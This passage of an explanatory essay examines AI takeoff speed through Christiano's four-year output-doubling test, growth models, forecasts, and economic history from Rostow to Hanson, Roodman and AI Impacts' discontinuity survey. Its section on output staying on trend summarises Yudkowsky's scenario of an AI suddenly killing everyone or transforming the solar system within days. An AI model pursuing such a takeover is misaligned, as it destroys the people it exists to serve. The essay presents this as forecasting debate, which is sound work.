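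Erdil was much more confident in a looser claim, giving a 95 percent chance that AGI would have a big impact on economic growth years before the point where the formula reaches infinity. In his simulations, growth in the year before that point was typically 30 to 70 percent. Someone could therefore be nearly certain that there will be some economic warning and still give the four-year test about even odds of being met.

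### An economy of people and AI

A takeoff can also fail the test when nothing about AI is accelerating. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. If the AI part starts very small, it can grow steadily for years with little effect on total output. By the time it noticeably affects world output, it may be about to transform the world. The post concludes that such a takeoff is slow in terms of technology but fast in terms of GDP.

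In the simple model in Christiano's reply, AI is a perfect substitute for people, so world output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 1 and AI output multiplies by *r* every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output reaches 1/(*r* − 2). The takeoff counts as slow if world output at least doubled over the four years before that moment.

| AI's yearly growth factor (*r*) | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | World output then | World output four years earlier | Growth over the four years | Result |
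|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 1.05 | 2.85 times | Slow |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.01 | 1.98 times | Boundary |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.50 times | Fast |

When AI output triples every year, world output doubles in the year when AI goes from 100 to 300 percent of human output. Over the previous four years, world output grew by a factor of only 1.98, just short of doubling. Christiano points out that human output would also have grown during that time. Even half a percent a year is enough for world output to double over those four years, so tripling is a good approximation to the boundary.

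At *r* = 4, AI output doubles every six months throughout. The takeoff is fast only because AI's growth has little effect on total output until AI is fairly large compared with the human economy.

In the model, even a slow takeoff may give little warning. At *r* = 2.5, world output grows by 4 percent in the first year of its four-year doubling, then by 9, 22 and 44 percent in the next three. An observer might not notice anything unusual until the second or third year, and the first one-year doubling begins about eight months after the fourth year ends.

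### Christiano's revised odds

Christiano gave a fast takeoff a 30 percent chance when he proposed the test. In his reply to the post, he raised this to 40 to 50 percent, with almost all of that probability on futures close to the boundary between slow and fast. People usually use "fast takeoff" to mean a much more abrupt jump. He put the chance of that below 10 percent, depending on the exact definition, and said it had continued to fall.

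Christiano believed that AGI's economic output was already more than tripling each year. Several things could still make the takeoff slower than his simple model implies. One is complementarity, where people and AI together produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone. For example, AI may handle short tasks while people manage the long projects these tasks belong to. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 30 percent chance that this particular kind of complementarity would make the takeoff unambiguously slow.

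The effect can be large enough to turn a fast takeoff into a slow one. Suppose complementarity adds a bonus to world output equal to twice the square root of human output times AI output. With *r* = 4, the first one-year doubling still begins when AI output is 0.5, but world output has by then more than doubled in four years, from 1.09 to 2.91 (a factor of 2.67). The takeoff is therefore slow, though it would be fast without the bonus. The boundary between slow and fast moves from about *r* = 3 to about *r* = 5.6. One reader of the post replied that real complementarity is low enough to ignore, but that a slow takeoff would be likely if this were wrong.

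Christiano also expected physical capital to limit AI progress. AI research needs new computers and large experimental training runs, so doubling the number of researchers wouldn't double the results. Investment was then driving much of AI's growth, but it would be harder to keep multiplying once it reached tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

Another reason to expect a faster takeoff is that a large share of AI systems might work on AI research, while only a small minority of people do. AI could then speed up its own development once it did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. World output would hardly have changed when that speedup began.

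This makes the result depend on how much the research done by AI is worth. Suppose that, without counting that research, world output grows smoothly from 100 to 130 over four years and then jumps to 300 in the fifth, which is a fast takeoff. Now suppose the research is worth nothing at the start, 80 after four years and 150 after five. If it is counted, world output goes from 100 to 210 after four years and 450 after five, and the takeoff is slow.

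Christiano thought it fairly likely that takeoff would be fast by some plausible measures of output and slow by others. One natural measure, in his view, treats human cognitive work as equally valuable in every field. A more charitable one values each activity by its future benefits, as alien accountants looking at Earth might. He thought a fast takeoff fairly unlikely by that measure, because research would count as valuable long before it paid off.

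He thought the biggest question was how large AGI revenue would get before AI transformed the world. If it reached tens of trillions of dollars, he thought a slow takeoff was very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the result would depend strongly on how the accounts valued speculative investment in AGI.

### Whether history contains a fast takeoff

AI Impacts checked whether a fast takeoff by this definition would be unprecedented. It used Wikipedia's estimates of past gross world product, most of which come from the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For each date, it calculated how long output had taken to double, then checked whether an earlier doubling, completed before that one began, had taken at most four times as long.

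Only two doublings of output appear not to have followed an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. Output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 to 3000 BC, but it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. The older case coincides with the beginning of agriculture.

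The evidence for that case is thin. AI Impacts warns that the records are sparse, and it infers the slow earlier growth from a few figures. Towards the end of the earlier period, output grew by $0.6 billion in 15,000 years. A doubling required growth of $1.8 billion, which would have taken about 45,000 years at that rate, or longer if growth had been speeding up.

The centuries after 1300 come close to being a third case. Output doubled in 300 years, and it had not doubled in the 1,200 years immediately before. But it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, so this period does not count as one. World output fell between 1100 and 1300, and AI Impacts suggests that such a recovery may be a different kind of event.

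AI Impacts also warns on its page, in a footnote dated 13 May 2020, that the spreadsheet behind the results is "temporarily wrong". The warning was still there after the page's last update in September. AI Impacts doesn't explain the error or say whether it affects the two cases.

The list of past doublings in *Hyperbolic growth* can be used to check the arithmetic but not the data, because it also relies on DeLong's estimates. From the year 0, the doublings took roughly 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years. No doubling took less than a quarter as long as the one before, and the largest proportional drop was from 600 years to 200. Between the 1,000-year and the 15-year doubling, the average shortening corresponds to a *b* of about 0.9. This agrees with AI Impacts' finding that nothing in the last two thousand years fails the test.

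If the two ancient cases are real, the drop in doubling time from 6,000 years to 1,000 years corresponds to a *b* of about 2.6. A fast takeoff would then have precedents, but only from the period when people were taking up farming, and nobody recorded the figures at the time. These precedents are weak evidence about how an industrial economy would behave.

### If output stays on trend until the end

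Yudkowsky rejects the idea that output is a good measure of takeoff speed. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he says he mainly expects growth to stay around 5 percent a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone. In that scenario, people would see no period of enormous economic growth, and output would not double within four years.

Yudkowsky's reason is partly that world output adds up a huge number of small things, which makes it one of the smoothest measures he knows (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky). Most products also pass through several stages, so a great improvement at one stage may do little for the total. Yudkowsky notes that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it took years. He expects regulation to hold back AI in the same way. In his example, a company might have AI good enough for a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few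 years before regulators approved the car.

He also thinks that almost-complete technologies can be nearly worthless. A car that handles 99 percent of road situations can't replace a driver, and 95 percent of the ability to build a self-replicating organism gives less than 10 percent of the effect. An AI that could build such organisms would no longer need the human economy, so the bottlenecks that had kept output growing smoothly wouldn't hold it back.

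Christiano replied that new technologies usually start small and have large effects only after people have improved them and built an industry around them. He considered nuclear weapons close to the most extreme exception, and noted that even they took years and tens of billions of dollars to develop. He thought AI looked like a typical industry that was growing quickly and becoming more predictable. On regulation, he thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build more factories, solar panels, robots and computers.

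He also considered the moment when AI's contribution catches up with people's. If AI improves gradually, it should be improving about as fast at that moment as it was shortly before. He expected AI's impact to take around a year to double at that point, rather than weeks. For AI to overtake people while its impact doubled in ten seconds, it would have to go from contributing almost nothing to contributing everything without passing through intermediate rates of growth.

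Yudkowsky rejected the idea that progress has a single measurable speed. He compared AI to a nuclear pile, where a small change in design separates a reaction that dies out from one that grows explosively. On this view, gradual improvement in the technology can still produce a sudden change in what it does. He and Christiano disagree partly about whether such a threshold exists, and partly about whether AI companies will earn trillions before they reach it. Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if AI research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

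Christiano suggested betting Yudkowsky that world output would grow by 10 percent in some year before the catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve, and wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic. If AI clearly caused the growth, he would accept it as a sign that Christiano's forecast was coming true. But Yudkowsky could win the bet only after the catastrophe had happened. Growth of 10 percent a year also doubles output in just over seven years, which is much slower than a four-year doubling.

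If Yudkowsky is right, the four-year test still describes output correctly, but people who watch output for a warning will get none, because the point of no return could pass while growth looks ordinary.

### When output never doubles in a year

The four-year test compares two doublings, so it works only if the one-year doubling eventually happens.

| Has output doubled in four years? | Does it ever double in one? | Result |
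|---|---|---|
| Yes, before the first one-year doubling begins | Yes | Slow |
| Not before the first one-year doubling begins | Yes | Fast |
| Yes | No | Unclear |
| No | No | No takeoff in output |

Suppose AI raises growth to 20 percent a year and it stays there. Output then doubles every 3.8 years but never within a single year. Someone could call this a slow takeoff because a four-year doubling occurred with no one-year doubling before it, while someone else could say the comparison doesn't apply because a one-year doubling never occurs.

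AI can even take over nearly the whole economy without producing a one-year doubling. If AI output doubles every year in the economy of people and AI while human output stays constant, world output never doubles within a year, because the human part doesn't grow. Ten years after AI matches human output, it produces 99.9 percent of everything. This is a takeoff by any ordinary definition, but the test doesn't determine whether it was fast.

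Physical limits could also keep growth below the threshold. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that each round of self-improvement takes some physical time, which simple growth equations leave out. Growth could accelerate as the rounds get shorter, but the acceleration would probably stop once they couldn't get any shorter. If output were then doubling every 18 months, it would never double in 12 months. Politics could have the same effect. Christiano has mentioned that a single dominant power might halt economic growth before it reaches four-year doublings.

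Yudkowsky's sudden catastrophe is harder to classify because it depends on whether the AI's production counts as world output. He says he is happy to predict a fast takeoff if an AI transforming the solar system within days counts as a doubling of world output. If output means only what people produce and buy, it falls to zero and never doubles in a year, so there is no takeoff in output.

Forecasts of the test also have to account for these cases. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the community forecast for *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) was a 57 percent chance of a slow takeoff. The forecast for the eight-year version, *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), was 61 percent. Forecasters on the site gave only a 43 percent chance that output would double in any four-year interval before 2050.

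A takeoff can't pass the four-year test without a four-year doubling, so 57 percent looks too high next to 43 percent. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain some of the gap. Forecasters may also have expected the four-year doubling to come after 2050, or assumed that a one-year doubling would happen and considered only what came before it.

Giving two probabilities would remove the ambiguity. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that output ever doubles in a year and that, if it does, there is a 60 percent chance that a four-year doubling comes first. The forecast is then 30 percent for a slow takeoff, 20 percent for a fast one and 50 percent for neither. Another forecaster could agree on the 60 percent but think a one-year doubling almost certain. That forecaster would put a slow takeoff at nearly 60 percent, and the two forecasts would differ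 only because the forecasters disagree about whether output will ever double in a year.

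## Growth transitions in economic history

Economists were arguing about the speed of a "take-off" four decades before AI researchers adopted the word. *The Stages of Economic Growth*, which the economic historian W. W. Rostow (1959) developed from a 1956 article, made take-off the third of five stages from a traditional economy to mass consumption. During the take-off, a few leading industries grow quickly by using modern techniques, as cotton textiles did in Britain, and growth starts to sustain itself.

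Rostow's take-off lasts about two decades. He chose this length because the economy has to show that it can absorb shocks, redirect its investment and resume growing. One sign of success is that the country can keep its net investment at 10 percent or more, though Rostow admits that defining the stage this way is "essentially tautological".

Rostow dates the British take-off to the two decades from about 1783. Its preconditions had been building up since the end of the Middle Ages, and Britain reached technological maturity only around 1850. The take-off was therefore a short part of a change that took centuries, although Bostrom's scheme would class a two-decade AI takeoff as slow.

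At a conference in 1960, the economist Simon Kuznets argued that no clear line separated Rostow's take-off stage from its preconditions, and that the available figures couldn't show a large rise in investment during it. In *Notes on the Take-Off*, Kuznets (1963) also regretted that Rostow had not explained how modern growth differs from traditional growth. Kuznets's own list of differences included sustained growth in output per person, a move to industry and cities, and a larger share of output going into capital.

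Rostow claims a partial victory in *Coda* (2012), which reviews the debate as of 1990. He points out that Kuznets had accepted a discontinuity by 1971 and had dated the beginning of modern growth in eight countries. Rostow found these dates quite consistent with his own. But the two could agree on roughly when modern growth began and still disagree about whether it arrived within twenty years.

### Britain's revised growth rates

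The figures for Britain have changed a great deal since then. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) compares estimates from the early 1980s with modern ones. The doubling times below are calculated from its growth rates.

| Estimates | Period | Growth of British output per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | 1761–1800 | 1.1% | 63 years |
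| Early 1980s | 1801–1830 | 2.7% | 26 years |
| Early 1980s | 1831–1860 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Modern | 1700–1760 | 0.67% | 104 years |
| Modern | 1760–1780 | 0.85% | 82 years |
| Modern | 1780–1800 | 1.48% | 47 years |
| Modern | 1800–1830 | 1.62% | 43 years |
| Modern | 1830–1856 | 2.36% | 30 years |

The old figures show growth more than doubling around 1800 and then leveling off, while the modern ones show it rising in several steps over more than a century. British output grew by about 120 percent between 1800 and 1830 on the old estimate, but by about 60 percent on the modern one.

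The old figures relied on 1962 work by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, who used an unsuitable price index to convert money incomes into real output. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley corrected the growth rates downwards in the 1980s and early 1990s. In 2015, Stephen Broadberry and colleagues rebuilt the figures from production records and found that growth in the first three decades of the nineteenth century was slower still.

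Another difficulty was how much weight to give the famous industries, cotton and iron. Between 1770 and 1815, cotton output grew by 2,200 percent and iron by 350 percent, while most other industries grew by 40 to 200 percent. One older index assumed that industries without records had grown at the average rate of those with records. This raised the effective weight of cotton and iron from 6 percent each to 12 percent, and made industry as a whole appear to have grown much faster.

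Crafts concludes that growth accelerated slowly and that there was "no Rostovian take off". Technological progress was dramatic but affected only a small part of the economy. He estimates that steam power added at most 0.014 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830.

Modern figures support Rostow's date of 1783 better than his description. The largest proportional increase in growth comes at 1780, when the rate rises from 0.85 to 1.48 percent a year. At the new rate, however, Britain's economy still takes 47 years to double, and the date of the increase depends partly on where the periods begin and end.

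*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) puts the start much earlier, based on estimates of English productivity from wages and population. Plague halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose because each remaining worker had more land to work. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630, both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which could hardly have happened if workers had become more productive.

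After that, wages rose relative to the level expected from the size of the population. The paper therefore dates the start of productivity growth to about 1600 and estimates the rate at 2 percent per decade until 1800 and 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860. Measured from 1600, England's transition to modern growth took over two centuries, whereas Rostow dates its start to 1783 and its length at two decades.

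### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Robin Hanson fits a model to 54 estimates of world output over the last two million years. In the model, the economy goes through growth modes, which are long periods of roughly steady exponential growth. A new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows faster than the rest until it dominates.

The revised version from May 2000 gives these figures:

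| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part of the economy | Doublings of output it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting (foraging) | 224,000 years | Start of the data, 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 9.2 |

Hanson dates a transition to the moment when the new mode's contribution overtakes the old one's. This puts the industrial transition at 2020, which looks strange because few people would say that farming dominated the economy of 1990. Hanson suggests that much of what people call the modern economy may still belong to the "old" mode. The new mode's distinguishing feature might be how specialists create and share scientific knowledge. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output was doubling about once a century.

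The model combines the two modes with a formula that lets a transition be sharp or gradual:

output = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

Here *x* is the old mode, *y* is the new mode, and *a* measures how far one replaces the other. If *a* is 1, the formula adds the two. A larger *a* gives a sharper transition, and an *a* close to zero gives a very gradual one. Hanson estimates *a* at 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which worked alongside farming and helped improve it.

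Adding the modes fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7, but it requires an extra mode. The Industrial Revolution then becomes two transitions, one in 1730 to a mode that doubles every 58 years and another in 1903 to one that doubles every 15 years. We therefore can't tell from the data how many transitions there were, let alone how sharp they were.

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that it will speed up growth about as much as earlier ones did. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. As a third case, he estimates that hunting grew about 150 times as fast as animal brains, whose maximum size doubled every 34 million years. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

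Three ratios are a very small sample, and estimates of the next doubling time have changed with the method. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), an announcement from June of that year, gave a range of one month to four years. The version that adds the growth modes together still allows anything from about two and a half weeks to four years.

The date of the next transition is even less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120. When Hanson fitted his model only to data up to 1900, it predicted that world output would grow 22-fold by 2000, but output actually grew 37-fold. The prediction was too low mainly because the model placed the industrial transition around 2060 instead of 2020.

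World output is doubling far more slowly than every 6.3 years. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson attributes this to a transition to industry that is still under way. Even allowing for that transition, the fitted model implies a doubling time of about 13 years around 2010, while world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. This gap is a reason to doubt the 6.3 years, and therefore the two weeks that Hanson derives from it.

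### Fast by the old doubling time, slow by the new one

Hanson's formula also makes it possible to calculate how long a transition takes. During a transition, the economy's growth rate moves from the old mode's rate to the new one's. Suppose the transition starts when growth has covered 10 percent of that distance and ends when it has covered 90 percent. Its length in years is then

6.34 / (*a* · (1/*N* − 1/*O*))

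where *O* and *N* are the old and new doubling times in years. The last row of the table uses Hanson's illustration of a next mode, which doubles every 2.3 weeks and has the same *a* as industry.

| Transition | Length in years | Length in old doubling times | Length in new doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting to farming | 2,400 | 0.01 | 2.7 |
| Farming to industry | 430 | 0.5 | 68 |
| Industry to a next mode | 3 | 0.5 | 68 |

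The transition to industry takes less than half of one farming-era doubling. If someone had plotted output once per farming-era doubling, the whole transition could have fallen between two points on the graph. But it lasts 68 industrial-era doublings, so it is extremely slow by the standard of industrial growth.

Which transition counts as more abrupt also depends on the unit of measurement. The transition to farming took more than five times as many years as the transition to industry, but Hanson calls the farming transition sharp and the industrial one smooth because he judges each against the growth rates before and after it.

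A later summary of his view, Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*, forecasts that the economy will change within five years to one that doubles every month or faster. Five years is a third of the doubling time in an economy that doubles every 15 years, but 60 times the doubling time in one that doubles monthly. A government used to 15-year doublings would have one or two elections in which to respond, while a firm in the new economy might see the transition as a long era.

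The illustrated next mode would also count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, because world output would fall well short of doubling in the four years before its first one-year doubling. The transition would still be smooth in Hanson's sense, since it is as gradual, relative to the growth modes before and after it, as the Industrial Revolution was.

### A single accelerating curve

Other economists explain the same history without separate modes. Michael Kremer, for example, proposed in 1993 that a larger population produces more ideas, and that everyone can use an idea once someone has had it. Better technology then feeds more people, who produce still more ideas. Growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, even if nothing special happens in 5000 BC or AD 1800.

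Roodman (2020) describes and extends this approach in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Kremer had used population data to estimate an exponent *b* of about 1.2, where *b* measures how strongly the growth rate rises with size. Roodman estimates 0.55 from world output since 10,000 BC, which means each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the one before.

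Roodman's model also includes random shocks, such as plagues, whose effects carry forward, so a shock that delays an invention can delay everything that would have built on it. When Roodman ran the model from 10,000 BC, one simulated history took off by 3000 BC, while others still hadn't by AD 5000. When the model starts from the actual output of 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years.

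Real output can't become infinite, and an earlier forecast of this kind has failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. But population growth peaked in 1968 and has since halved. Roodman takes his own result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. It might grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse.

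On Roodman's (2020) graph in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, history looks like a nearly straight line. He writes that the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle ripples". This is partly because the graph's time axis is logarithmic, counting back from 2047, so the stretch from 10,000 to 1,000 years before that date is as wide as the stretch from 1,000 to 100. The half-century from 1780 to 1830 takes up about 9 percent of that width, while the 90 years from 1947 to 2037 take up all of it.

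Hanson draws a similar graph that counts back from 2050, which he calls a somewhat arbitrary date. He also plots growth rates against the size of the economy. That graph needs no end date, but it is noisier and looks roughly like a staircase, which fits his growth modes better.

Roodman also tested whether the Industrial Revolution was a real break. He fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years many times. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. He then repeated this for later dates, adding the newer data each time, and growth was again unusually high in 1870 and 1913. Since 1990, growth has been lower than the model predicted.

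Three unusually high results in a row are unlikely to be due to chance. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke from the earlier pattern, and that his model isn't flexible enough to account for an event as large and sudden as the Industrial Revolution. His model's close overall fit and his straight line are therefore weaker evidence for a single curve than they first appear.

### Doubts about the early figures

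Ben Garfinkel, who has written a long review of this debate, thinks the data from before about 1500 are too poor to show steady acceleration. Most early output figures are population figures multiplied by an income near subsistence. A widely used population atlas, which Roodman quotes, defends its ancient estimates with the words "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

Garfinkel fitted an accelerating curve to population growth up to 1700 and found an exponent between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so the data don't rule out a long farming era with no acceleration. He also thinks foraging, farming and industrial societies grew for very different reasons. For example, foragers couldn't accumulate much capital because they kept moving, and farming societies had almost no organized research.

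Christiano disagreed. He calculated that if world output had grown as fast in the 10,000 years before AD 1 as it did between AD 1 and 1700, when it rose about fivefold, it would have increased about 13,000-fold, far more than anyone believes. Growth must therefore have sped up before 1700. But he conceded that the figure for AD 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If output only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase over the earlier period, which is much more plausible.

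Roodman replied to Garfinkel that the important question is whether the exponent relating the growth rate to output is above zero. Garfinkel had concentrated on rejecting an exponent of one, where the growth rate rises in direct proportion to output, but any positive exponent eventually leads to explosive growth. Roodman also objected that one can't say which model fits better without specifying how the errors behave, because any mismatch with the data could otherwise be dismissed as noise.

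Roodman agreed, though, that growth may have accelerated in episodes. He doubted that this would make the future much calmer, because if Hanson's next mode doubled output every few days, another might follow within days and double it every few seconds. He also knew of no simple theory that would produce such episodes, while the single curve follows from standard growth theory.

The early data are too weak to show which of the two accounts is right. Roodman's own results for the nineteenth century favour some kind of episode, but they don't show that growth was steady before it or will be steady afterwards.

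### Whether the Industrial Revolution broke the trend

The two accounts give different baselines for the Industrial Revolution. If growth is normally steady, each doubling of output should take as long as the one before. If growth normally accelerates as in Roodman's model, each should take about 68 percent as long. The table applies both rules to the doublings since 1570 in *Hyperbolic growth*.

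| Doubling ended | Years it took | Years expected from steady growth | Years expected from accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1765 | 200 | 600 | 410 |
| 1860 | 100 | 200 | 137 |
| 1900 | 40 | 100 | 68 |
| 1940 | 40 | 40 | 27 |
| 1960 | 20 | 40 | 27 |
| 1975 | 15 | 20 | 14 |
| 1995 | 20 | 15 | 10 |

If steady growth is the baseline, the doubling that ended in 1765 was three times as fast as expected, and the next two were at least twice as fast as expected. If accelerating growth is the baseline, all three were still faster than expected, but only by factors of about 2.1, 1.4 and 1.7.

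The accelerating baseline also makes recent history more surprising, because output took 20 years to double from 1975 to 1995, twice as long as that baseline predicts. The Industrial Revolution needs an explanation if one expects steady growth, but an observer who expects acceleration mainly has to explain the slowdown since 1975.

AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) explains that the answer matters for AI because, if the revolution broke the trend, new technologies can sometimes change the growth of the whole world economy by themselves. AI Impacts has no settled view, though on its own very crude graph of doubling time against output, the revolution is almost exactly on trend.

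The choice also affects whether an AI takeoff extrapolated from history counts as slow or fast. Roodman's exponent is well below 2, so a takeoff that followed his curve would pass Christiano's test and count as slow, while one that followed Hanson's next mode would count as fast. Two forecasters can therefore start from similar estimates of past output and both expect explosive growth this century, yet disagree about whether the takeoff will be slow or fast.

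### Scarce land and scarce labour

A third account focuses on the input that limits an economy's growth. Before the Industrial Revolution, that input was land. It supplied both food and energy, since fuel came from woodland and working animals ate crops. As more workers shared the same land, each produced less.

Bouscasse and colleagues found evidence that land became much less important after 1760. England's population and capital grew rapidly, which should have made land scarcer and pushed rents up sharply, but rents rose only modestly. The researchers link this to steam power, because an economy that gets its energy from coal needs far less land.

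Such a change can speed up growth even if technology doesn't otherwise improve. Suppose land accounts for half of production and doesn't grow, while labour and capital grow by 1.5 percent a year. Output then grows by about 0.75 percent a year. If land's share falls to a tenth, the same growth in labour and capital raises output by about 1.35 percent a year. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster output growth of the Industrial Revolution to this kind of structural change.

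How abrupt the revolution looks therefore depends on how a model treats land. If the paper's model kept land's importance fixed, it would show a much larger jump in productivity in 1810. The estimates also changed between drafts. An abstract in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) gives productivity growth of 4 percent per decade from 1600 to 1810, followed by a rapid acceleration. Another draft, *When Did Growth Begin?*, gives 3 percent until 1760 and 6 percent from 1770. The version Bouscasse and colleagues published in 2025 lowers the early figure to 2 percent.

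The evidence that land became less important is stronger than the evidence that steam engines were the reason. If Crafts is right that steam added almost nothing to productivity growth before 1830, steam can't explain much of the change in earlier decades. Coal also heated homes and workshops without any engine, and some industries sped up without relying on fossil fuels.

An argument published in 2026 applies this account to AI, with human labour in the place of land. The number of workers grows slowly, but people can build more computers and robots. If AI could replace labour throughout the economy, output could grow as fast as the machines do. The idea that replacing labour could cause explosive growth is older. Erdil, for example, pointed out in 2023 that automating a substantial share of tasks would greatly speed up growth.

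Suppose machines multiply by 20 percent a year while the number of workers stays constant. If labour accounts for 60 percent of production, output doubles about every 9.5 years. If labour's share falls to 10 percent, output doubles about every 4.2 years. The machines multiply at the same rate in both cases, so growth in the number of AI systems doesn't by itself determine how fast output will take off.

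Labour would stop limiting growth only if AI produced a large share of the economy's output and the AI industry needed very little human work, including the work of building data centres, making chips and generating electricity. Many forecasters track the growth of AI revenue, but the 2026 argument reports finding no serious estimate of how much labour the whole supply chain uses. It also acknowledges that labour's share of income had not yet fallen much.

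The comparison has limits. Labour has many more uses than land, so it may be harder to replace. Customers may also spend more on health care and other services that still need people, which would keep labour important even if AI took over many other tasks. And if growth depends on factories and power stations that take years to build, it could speed up gradually even after AI can do the work.

The argument compares England from 1600 to 1800 with the information economy from 1970 to 2022. In both periods a new sector grew while the old scarce input still limited growth in the economy as a whole. The AI takeoff has already lasted more than half a century if a takeoff starts with the new sector, but it may not have begun if the start is when labour stops being the main limit on growth.

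## Smooth change, sharp change and discontinuity

People use "slow" and "fast" for three properties of a takeoff. Duration is the time between two milestones. Smoothness is whether progress passes through the intermediate levels or skips them. Predictability is whether someone could have forecast the course of events.

A takeoff can be smooth and still be short. Scott Alexander compares Davidson's three-year forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though two points a millimetre apart are at almost the same height. Smooth progress can also be hard to predict, for example if it depends on how much investors decide to spend each year.

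A sharp change can be predictable. In 1957, the first intercontinental ballistic missile cut the time needed to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a ballistic missile has to travel at thousands of knots to cross an ocean at all. Rockets were also improving faster than planes. Someone following both could have forecast that the speed record would jump sharply as soon as rockets had the range.

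Arnold argues for "smooth" and "sharp" on the grounds that policymakers who hear "slow takeoff" will probably think they have plenty of time. Arnold would also accept "continuous" and "discontinuous", but doubts that people will keep using such long words. One reader objected that "smooth" still suggests a pace that ordinary people could follow and control. "Smooth" describes the shape of the change better than "slow" does, but writers still have to state the duration separately.

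### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what people would have expected by extrapolation. It measures a discontinuity's size by how many years earlier than expected the progress came. A discontinuity of 10 to 100 years is moderate, and one of at least 100 years is large.

Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new invention raises it to 800. The 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years at the old pace but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

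Subtracting the years that have passed can give odd results. If a technology makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth in one day, the discontinuity is zero, however sharp the change seems to people alive at the time.

The result also depends on which earlier trend one extrapolates. In an invented example, a record stays at 100 from 1800 to 1980, then rises steadily to 200 in 2000. A few days later, a new design reaches 250.

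| Earlier trend | Expected progress | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line since 1800 | 0.5 units a year | 100 years |
| Straight line since 1980 | 5 units a year | 10 years |
| Exponential growth since 1980 | Doubling every 20 years | 6.4 years |

The same jump can count as a large discontinuity, a barely moderate one, or none at all, depending on which past trend it is compared with. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* leaves the choice of trend to the researchers' judgement, with some rules of thumb. They lean towards exponential growth when the shape of the trend is unclear, and they usually wait for two leaps in a row before treating a faster pace as the new trend.

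Something similar happened with superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. The highest known temperature for superconductivity had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987, a new material raised it from about 30 kelvin to over 90, which AI Impacts counts as a discontinuity of 140 years. Around then, progress sped up to 5.7 kelvin a year. At that rate, a gain of 60 kelvin would take about ten and a half years.

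An accelerating baseline can make a jump look even smaller. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Using British warships as a proxy for all ships, AI Impacts estimates that it was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. Grace explains that the hyperbolic trend reached infinity about that many years later, so even a far larger ship couldn't have been much further ahead.

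The same limit applies to any hyperbolic baseline. Roodman's median curve for world output reaches infinity in 2047, so even a millionfold increase overnight in 2026 would put output no more than 21 years ahead of the curve.

### What the survey found

AI Impacts looked for discontinuities in 38 historical trends. Twenty of the trends had at least one, and 12 had one that was both large and "robust", meaning that the researchers judged it a clear departure from the earlier trend. Ten events caused all of the large, robust discontinuities. These events include the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons. On average, large, robust discontinuities accounted for 14 percent of a trend's total progress.

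AI Impacts treats these figures as a loose upper bound on how common discontinuities are in technology generally, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain them. Grace warns that much of the data is unreliable, though she expects the broad outlines to be correct.

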